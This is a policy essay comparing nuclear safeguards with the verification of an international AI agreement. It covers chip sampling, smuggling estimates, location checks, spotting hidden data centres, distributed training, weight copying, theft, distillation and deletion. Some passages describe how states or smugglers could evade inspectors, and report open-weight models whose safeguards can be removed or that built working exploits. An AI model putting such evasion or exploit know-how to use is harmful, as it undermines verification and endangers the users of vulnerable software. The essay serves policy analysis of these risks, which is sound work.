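The physical properties of fissile material explain why cheating took so long and why some evidence of it survived. Libya and Iran spent years on enrichment because enriched uranium cannot be copied and sent like software. Inspectors could tell the age of North Korea's plutonium from the material itself, and Syria could not remove every uranium particle even after demolishing the building. The need for chips could cause some of the same delay for AI, but so far chips leave no comparable lasting traces.

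Iraq offers the best evidence on inspection rights, because the same agency inspected the same country under different powers. Its inspectors found almost nothing wrong in a decade with ordinary powers, then uncovered most of the programme within months once they had Security Council powers. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the added powers, because Iraq had just lost a war and defectors were providing information.

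Intelligence worked best when a government also had leverage over the country involved. In 1988, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, who had been working for the CIA, left for the United States with evidence of a weapons programme. Taiwan depended on the United States for protection, and Washington made it shut down the reactor at the center of the effort. North Korea did not depend on any country in that way, and good evidence from inspectors four years later did not stop it.

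The largest part of the success may have little to do with detection. Asterisk cites President Kennedy's 1963 warning that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine states have them today, although about two dozen retain some ability to build them. Robichaud argues that most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against a bomb. Alliances protected many of them, export controls and sanctions increased the burden of pursuing one, and horror at the use of nuclear weapons led to a norm against acquiring them. He thinks a patient cheater would probably succeed even now.

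If he is right, the IAEA has mostly been reassuring governments about neighbors that did not badly want a bomb, which is much easier than restraining ones that do. An AI agency would start with less of this advantage, since almost every government wants advanced AI and nothing like Hiroshima has turned them against it. A limit on only the very largest training runs would barely constrain most countries, because few could carry out such runs anyway. The few that could have the strongest reasons to cheat, and the United States and China, unlike Taiwan in 1988, have no protector that could make them stop.

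## Can hidden chips and data centers be found?

To break an AI agreement in secret, a government would need chips that inspectors didn't know about and somewhere to run them. Nuclear inspectors have been good at counting what states declared but poor at finding secret plants. Counting chips should go better than counting plutonium did. But the world now has so many AI chips that even if inspectors missed only a small share, those chips could be enough to train a leading model.

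### Checking a list of chips

Because chips are separate items, inspectors can check a long list of them by sampling a small number. If 1% of the chips are missing, about 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, since 0.99^300 is about 5%. The length of the list hardly matters, so 300 checks are enough for 100,000 chips or 20 million. Smaller losses require more checks for the same chance of detection, roughly three divided by the missing share, or 3,000 for a 0.1% loss.

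But 1% of the world's AI chips is now a very large number. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, measures the total in H100-equivalents. A chip that can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as two. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April correction of about a million H100-equivalents, or around 5% of the total, which puts the stock near 20 million. One percent of that is about 200,000, as many as the world's largest AI data center had in February 2025, according to Epoch AI.

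| Chips missing (H100-equivalents) | Share of 20 million | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1% | 300 | 6 days |
| 20,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 2 months |
| 2,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 19 months |

Real training runs keep chips well below full speed, so these times are too short, perhaps by a factor of two or three. Even so, a check that could detect only losses of 1% or more would be much too weak, because a cheater with a tenth of that many chips could pass 10^25 FLOP, the level Shavit used in his example, within weeks. More checks are feasible, since 30 inspectors could check 30,000 chips a year at Shavit's pace of 1,000 chips per inspector.

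These figures will get worse. Annual sales of computing capacity are growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the total stock grows at the same rate, 1% of it will be about 500,000 H100-equivalents by early 2027, and the number of checks needed to notice that 20,000 are missing will rise from 3,000 to 7,500.

Inspectors would also have to sort out innocent discrepancies from routine repairs. If technicians' unrecorded swaps made 0.1% of the entries wrong, 3,000 checks would almost certainly turn up at least one discrepancy, just as they would if someone had hidden 20,000 chips.

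Inspectors should also sample chips by computing power, not just by number. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes with Google, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. A cheater would rather divert one of these chips than one H100, because each has about 2.5 times the computing power. The IAEA handles a similar problem by grouping items of the same kind and sampling each group separately, and a chip agency could do the same.

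### Chips that never reach the list

Sampling can reveal that listed chips are missing, but it can't find chips that were never listed, so the starting list needs to be complete. When South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, the IAEA had to check whether its first declaration was complete, and inspectors spent months reconstructing the output of its enrichment plants from old operating records. For chips, inspectors could use manufacturers' sales records. These show how many chips exist, but they become less useful for finding a chip each time someone resells it.

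At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Jensen Huang admitted that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him saying that it happens "from our customers' customers' customer". Huang's remarks on export controls usually favor Nvidia's sales, so an admission that hurt the company carries more weight.

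Researchers have tried to estimate how many chips have been smuggled into China since the United States restricted sales there in October 2022. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips (CNAS, 2025). Listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for individual cards. Taken at face value, the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable. It estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% range from 20,000 to 800,000.

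Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the count to the end of 2025 and reaches a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's computing power. Epoch built this from two separate estimates:

- Working from the export side, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing (nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents), discounted for false allegations and scaled up for undetected cases. The median was about 530,000.
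- Working from the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of sellers by their likely sales and got about 700,000.

The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because some cases appear in both and the model of Chinese sellers follows the method CNAS used. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk reached 452,000 for the same period, but he also started from the CNAS figure. The export-side estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch's middle guess, based on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that 25% of smuggling is detected, but its range runs from 10% to 80%, which can change the estimate eightfold.

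Two cases also account for nearly 90% of the missing chips on the export side, and no court has ruled on either. The larger involves servers from Supermicro, an American manufacturer. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), prosecutors alleged in March 2026 that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that about $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks. The prosecutors also say the accused used replica servers to deceive inspectors, much as a state could use dummy fuel assemblies to deceive nuclear inspectors.

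The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg's reporters found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia's staff had cataloged about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. In material-balance terms, about 50,000 chips were unaccounted for. They may be in storage or at sites that Nvidia didn't visit, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling, but that its general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after Nvidia was refused some inspections. The US Justice Department is investigating.

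Someone noticed the missing chips in much the way an IAEA inspector might notice missing nuclear material. The records didn't balance, and the gap was far too large to be a clerical error. Unlike the IAEA, though, Nvidia is a supplier with no right to enter a customer's building. It could refuse further sales, but it couldn't insist on seeing the missing chips.

Mismatched customs records can also be a sign of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, since differences like this can have innocent causes, such as goods passing through a third country. The IAEA compares the reports of shipping and receiving countries in much the same way.

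The smuggling record counts only partly against chip accounts, because export controls had no register, seals or resident inspectors, and the buyer's government didn't mind. Epoch notes that selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China. If China joined an agreement, it would have to declare those chips, and a Chinese company caught with unlisted ones would be breaking China's commitments. But I don't expect this to stop a government that wanted a secret stock, since it would have its own reason to smuggle and could do it better than a private company. The smuggled chips already in China would also have to be listed at the start, and nobody outside China could tell whether the declared number was right, because estimates range so widely.

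### China's own chips

Some chips never cross a border. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend AI chips in 2024 and forecasts 805,000 for 2025. Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024, according to an Epoch estimate quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026). That figure includes legal imports but not smuggled chips.

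Huawei's output is much smaller than Nvidia's, mainly because Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Epoch AI calculates that in 2028 Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia, or about 11% if it smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of usable memory. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, also describes closing the gap as virtually impossible for Huawei. These estimates cast doubt on Huang's claim in May 2026 that China has all the chips it needs.

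But 1% of Nvidia's output is still a lot of chips. If Nvidia sold 20 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about as many as the whole world had in early 2026, Huawei would make 200,000 at 1% of that output. A state whose chipmakers were far behind in the market could still make enough chips for a secret training run.

China has few places to make AI chips. When SemiAnalysis wrote, one company, SMIC, produced all of Huawei's chips in volume, so inspectors with access to its factories could count nearly all of them as they were made. Without access, inspectors would depend on estimates like those above, and Epoch's ranges for most chips span a factor of two. Iran's centrifuges showed how hard it is to rebuild such a count after a gap of a few years.

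### Checking a chip's location from far away

Remote checks could cover the time between inspectors' visits by inferring a chip's rough location from how quickly it answers a trusted server. The method has worked in a demonstration on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 km away. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Hainan would need at least 12 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without the chip's secret key.

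The method is cheap. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research finding that fewer than 500 such servers would give good accuracy worldwide, and says Nvidia would only need to update the software built into its chips.

Nvidia now has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. Reuters first described the technology in December 2025, and on November 30, 2026, it reported that Nvidia would require the tool for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date or list of covered chip models. Nvidia says the tool runs on more than 100,000 chips. Even if each were equivalent to three H100s, that would be about 1.5% of the world's stock.

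The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best, according to a Tech Times report cited by Voltgrid News. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for a bill that would require location checks, gives about 50 miles. At either accuracy, a check can show that a chip has left Malaysia for China, but an inspector can't use it to distinguish a declared data center from a warehouse across the same city. The checks therefore suit export controls better than a treaty, whose inspectors would worry most about chips that had moved a short distance within a country.

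A further weakness is that Nvidia's customers install Fleet Intelligence themselves, whereas the IAEA owns its seals and cameras. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software works with three generations of chips, but only the two newest can prove their identity cryptographically through it. It doesn't cover Huawei's chips. China is also unlikely to accept an American company holding the keys. Its cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about hidden access to the company's chips, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*.

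Identifying chips might not require keys. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognizing each chip by tiny differences in its hardware, much as the IAEA recognizes a seal by its individual markings. They re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. A treaty would need fingerprints that stay recognizable for years among millions of chips, even if a government with its own chip engineers tries to imitate them.

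None of these checks shows who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia without importing anything, which is why the US Commerce Department brought in rules on remote access in November 2026. Under a treaty, a declared data center might likewise do forbidden work for a customer abroad.

### What a large site gives away

A state that keeps some chips off the list still has to power and cool them. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch estimates that a whole data center uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, so each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes about 39 gigawatt-hours, however many chips share the work. Modern centrifuges need about 0.27 gigawatt-hours to enrich one significant quantity of uranium. Even the old gaseous diffusion plants, which satellites could find, would have needed only about 13.5 gigawatt-hours.

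Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, and the equipment that removes it sits outdoors. Analysts can count the cooling units in a satellite image and work out how much power the building uses. Epoch AI did this for Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, and its *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the computing equipment there draws 170 megawatts and provides 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch puts this at 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

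Analysts can work out a site's power use from an image, but they need other sources to identify its chips. Epoch inferred that Horinger uses Ascend chips, partly from company disclosures. A site using the same power would have at least 50% more computing capacity if it were filled with H100s, and even more with newer Nvidia chips.

Epoch's work is limited evidence about whether secret sites can be found. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a related 2025 study, cataloged more than 500 systems from public data, and most of their owners had willingly announced them. Analysts can measure a site well when they know where to look, but no one has published a test of whether they can pick out an unannounced one from a whole country's industry.

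Thermal imaging can expose false claims about a known site. In 2025, environmental lawyers paid for thermal photographs of the gas turbines that powered the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis. More than 30 turbines were hot, although local officials had said about 15 were running. Colossus 1 also shows the limits of watching for construction, because its owner converted a disused appliance factory in about four months.

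Whether a hidden site would stand out depends mostly on its size:

| H100s at one site | Power | Ordinary users of similar power | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 280 MW | An aluminium smelter | New high-voltage lines, a large substation, long rows of cooling units |
| 20,000 | 28 MW | A paper mill or a commercial data center | A modest substation and cooling units on the roof |
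| 2,000 | 2.8 MW | A large hospital or a food factory | Very little |

A hidden data center that draws a few tens of megawatts or less is probably hard to distinguish from ordinary industrial sites. This threshold is a rough judgment. Sites above 100 megawatts are rare enough for analysts to examine individually, but sites of 20 or 30 megawatts are common. With newer chips, which do more calculation per watt, a site of that size could hold the equivalent of 40,000 H100s or more.

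Power use alone can't show what a building is used for. Ansari notes that it doesn't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. The method's usefulness depends on that rate. If a country had 2,000 sites of 20 to 50 megawatts and analysts could correctly clear 95% of the innocent ones, inspectors would still have about 100 to visit, which a well-staffed agency could manage. If the country also had 50,000 sites of 2 or 3 megawatts, the same method would add 2,500 visits. Inspectors would also need a right to visit undeclared sites, like the one in the Additional Protocol. The electricity records would come from a utility that the suspected government might control.

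Purchases leave evidence too. A large site needs transformers, generators, cooling equipment and fast networking gear, often ordered long in advance from a limited number of firms. Ordinary data centers buy the same things, so it is harder to infer a buyer's purpose from these orders than from an order for centrifuge parts.

### Many small sites

A state could avoid building a large data center by splitting a training run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart expect cheaters to do this under a ban on large runs, perhaps with around 5,000 chips at each site. At full speed, about 13,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in ninety days, and they would fit in three such sites of roughly 7 megawatts each.

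Slow connections between sites used to make it impractical to split training across them. In ordinary training, the chips share their adjustments to the weights after every step, and a step may take only seconds. Over a ten-gigabit connection between sites, one exchange takes about 13 minutes for a model with a trillion weights, so the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that each site can instead train by itself for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. If a step takes ten seconds and the sites combine results every 500 steps, the exchange adds only about a sixth to the training time. However, the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same compute.

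Published training runs over the open internet have been far smaller than the leading runs. In late 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines spread over three continents. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, estimated from the model's size and its trillion tokens (fragments of words) of training text. DeepSeek-R1, released two months later, took nearly seventy times as much compute. GPT-3 took five times as much as INTELLECT-1 in 2020, which puts INTELLECT-1 more than four years behind the frontier in compute.

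That lag shouldn't reassure treaty negotiators much. INTELLECT-1 used at most 112 chips at once, so its size reflects a small budget as well as the difficulty of the method. Companies with private networks are much less limited, and Google trained Gemini Ultra across several of its own data centers in 2023. A government could lay its own fiber between a few sites, and the gap between its secret distributed run and the frontier would then depend mainly on how many chips it had hidden.

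Spreading a training run across more sites makes each one harder to find, but it also gives inspectors more sites to discover. If inspectors had a 10% chance of discovering any given site in a year, they would have a 27% chance of finding at least one of three sites and a 99% chance of finding at least one of forty. A modest run could therefore stay hidden much more easily than one that tried to match Colossus 2 from scattered buildings.

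More sites also mean more people who know about them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement and gives more weight to whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Unlike monitoring devices attached to chips, these sources can reveal a building that no inspector has entered. If each of 300 people who knew about a secret site had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 95%.

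In practice, people don't decide independently whether to report a secret project, and a government can choose loyal staff, tell most of them nothing and threaten the rest. Baker and colleagues therefore say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes are. In the nuclear cases, informants and intelligence agencies found secret plants more often than routine inspections did, but sometimes only after years of construction, whereas a secret training run could be over within months.

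## What can be controlled once a model has been copied

A secret training run ends with a file, and from then on the operator needs neither the building nor most of the chips.

### Training, copying and running

At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model is eight trillion bits, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can send in about 13 minutes. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Forkast (2026), and would take about 37 minutes.

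One byte per weight is a realistic size. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the one-byte version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). CAISI also reproduced some of Z.ai's published results to check that the compression had not significantly harmed the model's performance.

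The main requirement for running a model is enough chip memory to hold it. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so a standard server with eight of them has 1,128. A trillion-weight model fits on one such server, with about 130 gigabytes left for the text it is working on. Kimi K3 would need three.

Training takes far more hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an earlier model with about a trillion weights. The figures in the table are for chips that each sustain 10^15 FLOP per second, which is faster than chips run in real training.

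| Task | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model with 10^26 FLOP | 13,000 | 90 days |
| Train Kimi K2.5 | 750 | 90 days |
| Copy a trillion weights | None | 14 minutes |
| Run one copy | 8 | As long as the owner likes |

Someone who gets the file therefore needs between a hundredth and a sixteen-hundredth of the developer's chips. They can also run the model without the developer's servers. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI's staff downloaded it from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran it on their own cloud servers without connecting to those of its developer, Z.ai.

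### Open release

Most copies spread because a developer chose to publish the weights. Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, rose from 4.5% at the start of 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Nearly all the largest and best open-weight models are now Chinese.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer watch for misuse, ban users, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

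A copied model keeps the safeguards trained into it, but anyone with the weights can remove them. Even when left in place, they are incomplete. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of ten tasks that required it to build a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. AISI's testers asked again when DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of their tasks.

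The last chance to intervene is between the announcement of a model and the publication of its weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and promised the weights by July 27. The British and American agencies UK AISI and CAISI tested the model in the interval. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the latest closed models at cyberattacks. Forkast reports that, four days before the planned release, the agencies also found that its safeguards did not block such attacks. Neither agency had the power to make a Chinese company delay a release.

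Their own governments have few rules on this either. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing some closed models, but it doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. When the White House hinted in late July at banning American companies from using Chinese models, Nvidia's Jensen Huang published an open letter against restricting open models. @IT reports that 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed it by the end of that week.

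Some of the opposition rests on a good argument. During the July attack on Hugging Face, safeguards blocked the company's requests to closed models for help, so it used a GLM model to defend itself. A critic quoted by The Next Web replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

A ban on publishing the most capable model weights would be among the easiest AI rules to verify, because any violation would be public. But the ban would have to prevent publication, since by the time inspectors found a violation, others would already have copies of the weights.

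### How far open models trail closed ones

Even if a developer protects its closed weights perfectly, an ability stays exclusive only until another developer publishes a model that has it. The length of that delay depends on what you measure.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model trailed the leading model by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. It compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a gap of three months.

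This method favors open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of Epoch's statistical resamplings. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, five months older, scored 153.5. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap widely. If Epoch had required a higher score outright, the average gap would have been six months. Epoch also warns that both figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and companies with closed models don't always release their best models.

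AISI measures only skill at cyberattacks. It gave models 70 short tasks, some suited to novices and others to experts, and also tested them in simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In the networks, it did about as well as a model almost seven months older, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

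Later results don't clearly show that the gap between open and closed models is closing. AISI warned that its finding was not a prediction of whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models had made in April 2026. In October, Epoch's Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open models took to match the scores of earlier closed models. As of December 3, the count was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon's Ergo.

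| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Combined score on many tests | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2's overall ability | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Combined score on cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Time taken to reach earlier closed scores | 3 to 6 months |

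The best closed models are roughly half a year ahead of those available to everyone. AISI treats this lead as time for defenders to prepare by using the closed models to find and fix weaknesses before everyone has something similar. Half a year is useful to a software company that can issue a patch, but much less useful to a hospital with old equipment or a government that needs to negotiate a treaty.

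### Theft

RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government for its 2024 study of how developers could keep weights from being stolen. The study concentrated on weights because they contain the results of the expensive steps in building a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a model, a thief who has the weights needs only chips and the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

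At least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly by then: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive helped write the RAND report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack model weights. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of increasing capability, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced state operations, and described a level of security to match each. It concluded that adequate protection would take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be".

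The size of the weights makes them harder to steal. Almost everyone who uses a model needs its answers, not its weights, so a company can keep the weights behind an interface that returns only text. If a server writes 5,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each, a thief limited to that output would need about 19 months to extract a terabyte. A thief who could use all the output of a data center with a thousand such servers would need about 14 hours.

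Anthropic announced limits on outgoing traffic of this kind in May 2025, when it tightened security for its most capable model at the time. The security standard it adopted was meant to stop criminals and most other attackers, but Anthropic did not claim it would stop a leading intelligence service that had singled the company out. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what companies say about such measures. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the leading American companies are asking Congress for an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against theft.

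Know-how is harder to guard than weights. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many employees need to know it. According to a later RAND report, the ideas that make training more efficient are harder to protect because they are spread among so many people and documents, but companies can still reduce the risk substantially.

Weight security would provide only part of what nuclear safeguards provide, because it protects an honest owner from outsiders, whereas IAEA inspectors have to consider that the owner may be cheating. A government that wants to copy a model out of its own data center can switch off the limits on outgoing traffic. Under a treaty, foreign inspectors would have to monitor the outgoing connections, and the data center's operator would worry about what else they might read.

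### Distillation

A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities without getting the file. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Uranium has no equivalent, since nobody can make fissile material by buying electricity from a reactor.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If the exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they contained 32 billion tokens, or about 130 gigabytes of text. At $25 per million tokens, that would have cost $800,000, about 1% of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. A limit on outgoing traffic can't prevent this, because the answers leave through the same channel as answers to ordinary users.

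In July, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model, according to The Decoder. Several Chinese companies deny that their progress comes from distillation. The accusers are competitors and a rival government, and they have published little that outsiders can check.

According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's test results fit the accusation of distillation, since the model did well overall but poorly at cyberattacks. A distilled model could plausibly have this weakness because closed models block many hacking requests, which leaves few examples to train on. But open models also generally do worse than closed ones on unfamiliar tests, so the pattern would be unsurprising even without distillation.

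Companies object to distillation as a breach of their terms of service because it is unclear whether copyright covers it. They also look for suspicious accounts and hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is the most useful material for training. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that these defenses were causing trouble for DeepSeek, and that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

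The same article lists limited access to chips as another cause. The United States had tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had reportedly postponed releases because it could get fewer advanced chips. Because both changes happened at once, nobody can tell how much of any delay comes from each.

Developers who use distillation still need chips, because they usually have to train a capable model of their own before another model's answers can improve it much. But distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce a given ability, which weakens any rule based on the size of a training run. Ansari points out that neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent way to check whether developers have used distillation to stay under a compute threshold.

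### Diluting uranium and deleting a file

If states wanted to eliminate a dangerous model, they would want something like the verified elimination that arms control has achieved for weapon material. The largest example is a 1993 agreement under which Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, mostly from dismantled warheads, and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. By the IAEA's measure, this was enough for about 18,000 weapons. Shipments continued until 2013, and for much of that time the fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity.

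Russian plants mixed each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium with roughly 30 kilograms of slightly enriched uranium, which lowered the share of uranium-235 from about 90% to between 4% and 5%. American instruments on the pipes measured flow and enrichment before and after mixing, so the buyer didn't have to rely on Russian records.

Dilution can be reversed, but only with an enrichment plant. Making one significant quantity from fuel enriched to 4.4% takes about 600 kg of that fuel and 1,700 separative work units, about a third of the enrichment work needed when starting from natural uranium. Inspectors could look for the plant or for the missing fuel.

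The program showed only that Russia had diluted the uranium it presented. Russia kept a large stock, and no instrument could rule out hidden uranium. But each kilogram diluted reduced the world's stock of highly enriched uranium, and replacing it would have taken the same enrichment work again.

An inspector can also confirm that a particular copy of a model no longer exists, for example by watching a machine shred the drive. Computer scientists have designed a test that leaves the device intact. The inspector fills its entire memory with random data and asks for the data back. If the device returns all of it, there is no room left for the model. But destroying one copy does not affect any others. The owner could easily have made another a minute before the inspector came, and the drive holding it would weigh and look the same as any other. The Swiss government had this problem with the Khan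 network's bomb designs, when copies of files it had destroyed turned up in its own prosecutor's archive.

Statements from the people involved are some evidence that a model has been deleted. A company with a small staff and well-kept transfer logs could probably convince a friendly government, since a lie would need several people to keep quiet. A rival government would want proof, and there is no way to prove deletion. The nearest substitute is to prevent copying from the start. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data center, which inspectors would watch closely. This could work for a model that has never left the building, but not for one that is already on Hugging Face.

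### Copies still take chips to run

Supporters of chip controls reply that each copy of a model needs hardware for as long as it runs, so a government that controls the chips still controls how much anyone can do with a stolen or published model.

A cluster of 100,000 H200 chips, with eight chips to a server, has 12,500 servers. It can hold 12,500 copies of a trillion-weight model, or about 4,200 copies of one as large as Kimi K3. Each copy can handle many tasks at once. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its eight-chip servers averaged about 14,800 tokens of output a second on a model with 671 billion weights. If a server with a larger model produces 5,000 tokens a second, it can run 100 tasks at 50 tokens a second each, which is much faster than a person can write. The cluster could then run 1.25 million tasks at once. Real throughput varies severalfold with the model and the task, so this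 is an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The number of chips can also affect how well a model works. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain new abilities from extra computation while they run, without further training. A group with a single server would have to choose between using the model for many tasks and running it for longer on a few.

However, chips that run copies are harder to find than chips that train a model. Training chips have to exchange results constantly, which favors large sites. Servers that each hold a whole copy don't need to communicate with each other, so a cheater could put one in each of a thousand ordinary offices. One server draws about 11 kilowatts including cooling, roughly what a home charger for an electric car can draw. Satellites and electricity records would not reveal these servers, so inspectors would have to rely on a register of every chip.

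Inspectors could also restrict what declared chips can be used for. Scher and Thiergart propose connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and only enough bandwidth to the outside for text. Each group could run a model for its users but could not usefully join others in a large training run. At full speed, 128 chips each performing 10^15 FLOP per second would need 25 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only 90 days to reach 10^24, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. The restriction therefore works much better against the largest training runs than against medium ones. Scher and Thiergart think it would need only minor changes to existing technology.

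### Harms that need one copy and harms that need many

How much chip controls help depends on how many copies of a model a harmful use requires, and some uses require only one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six releases of Firefox from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each exploit cost about $1,000. At $3 per chip-hour, $1,000 would rent an eight-chip server for about 42 hours. Advice on making a pathogen would take less computing, since a user might need only a few hundred pages of text.

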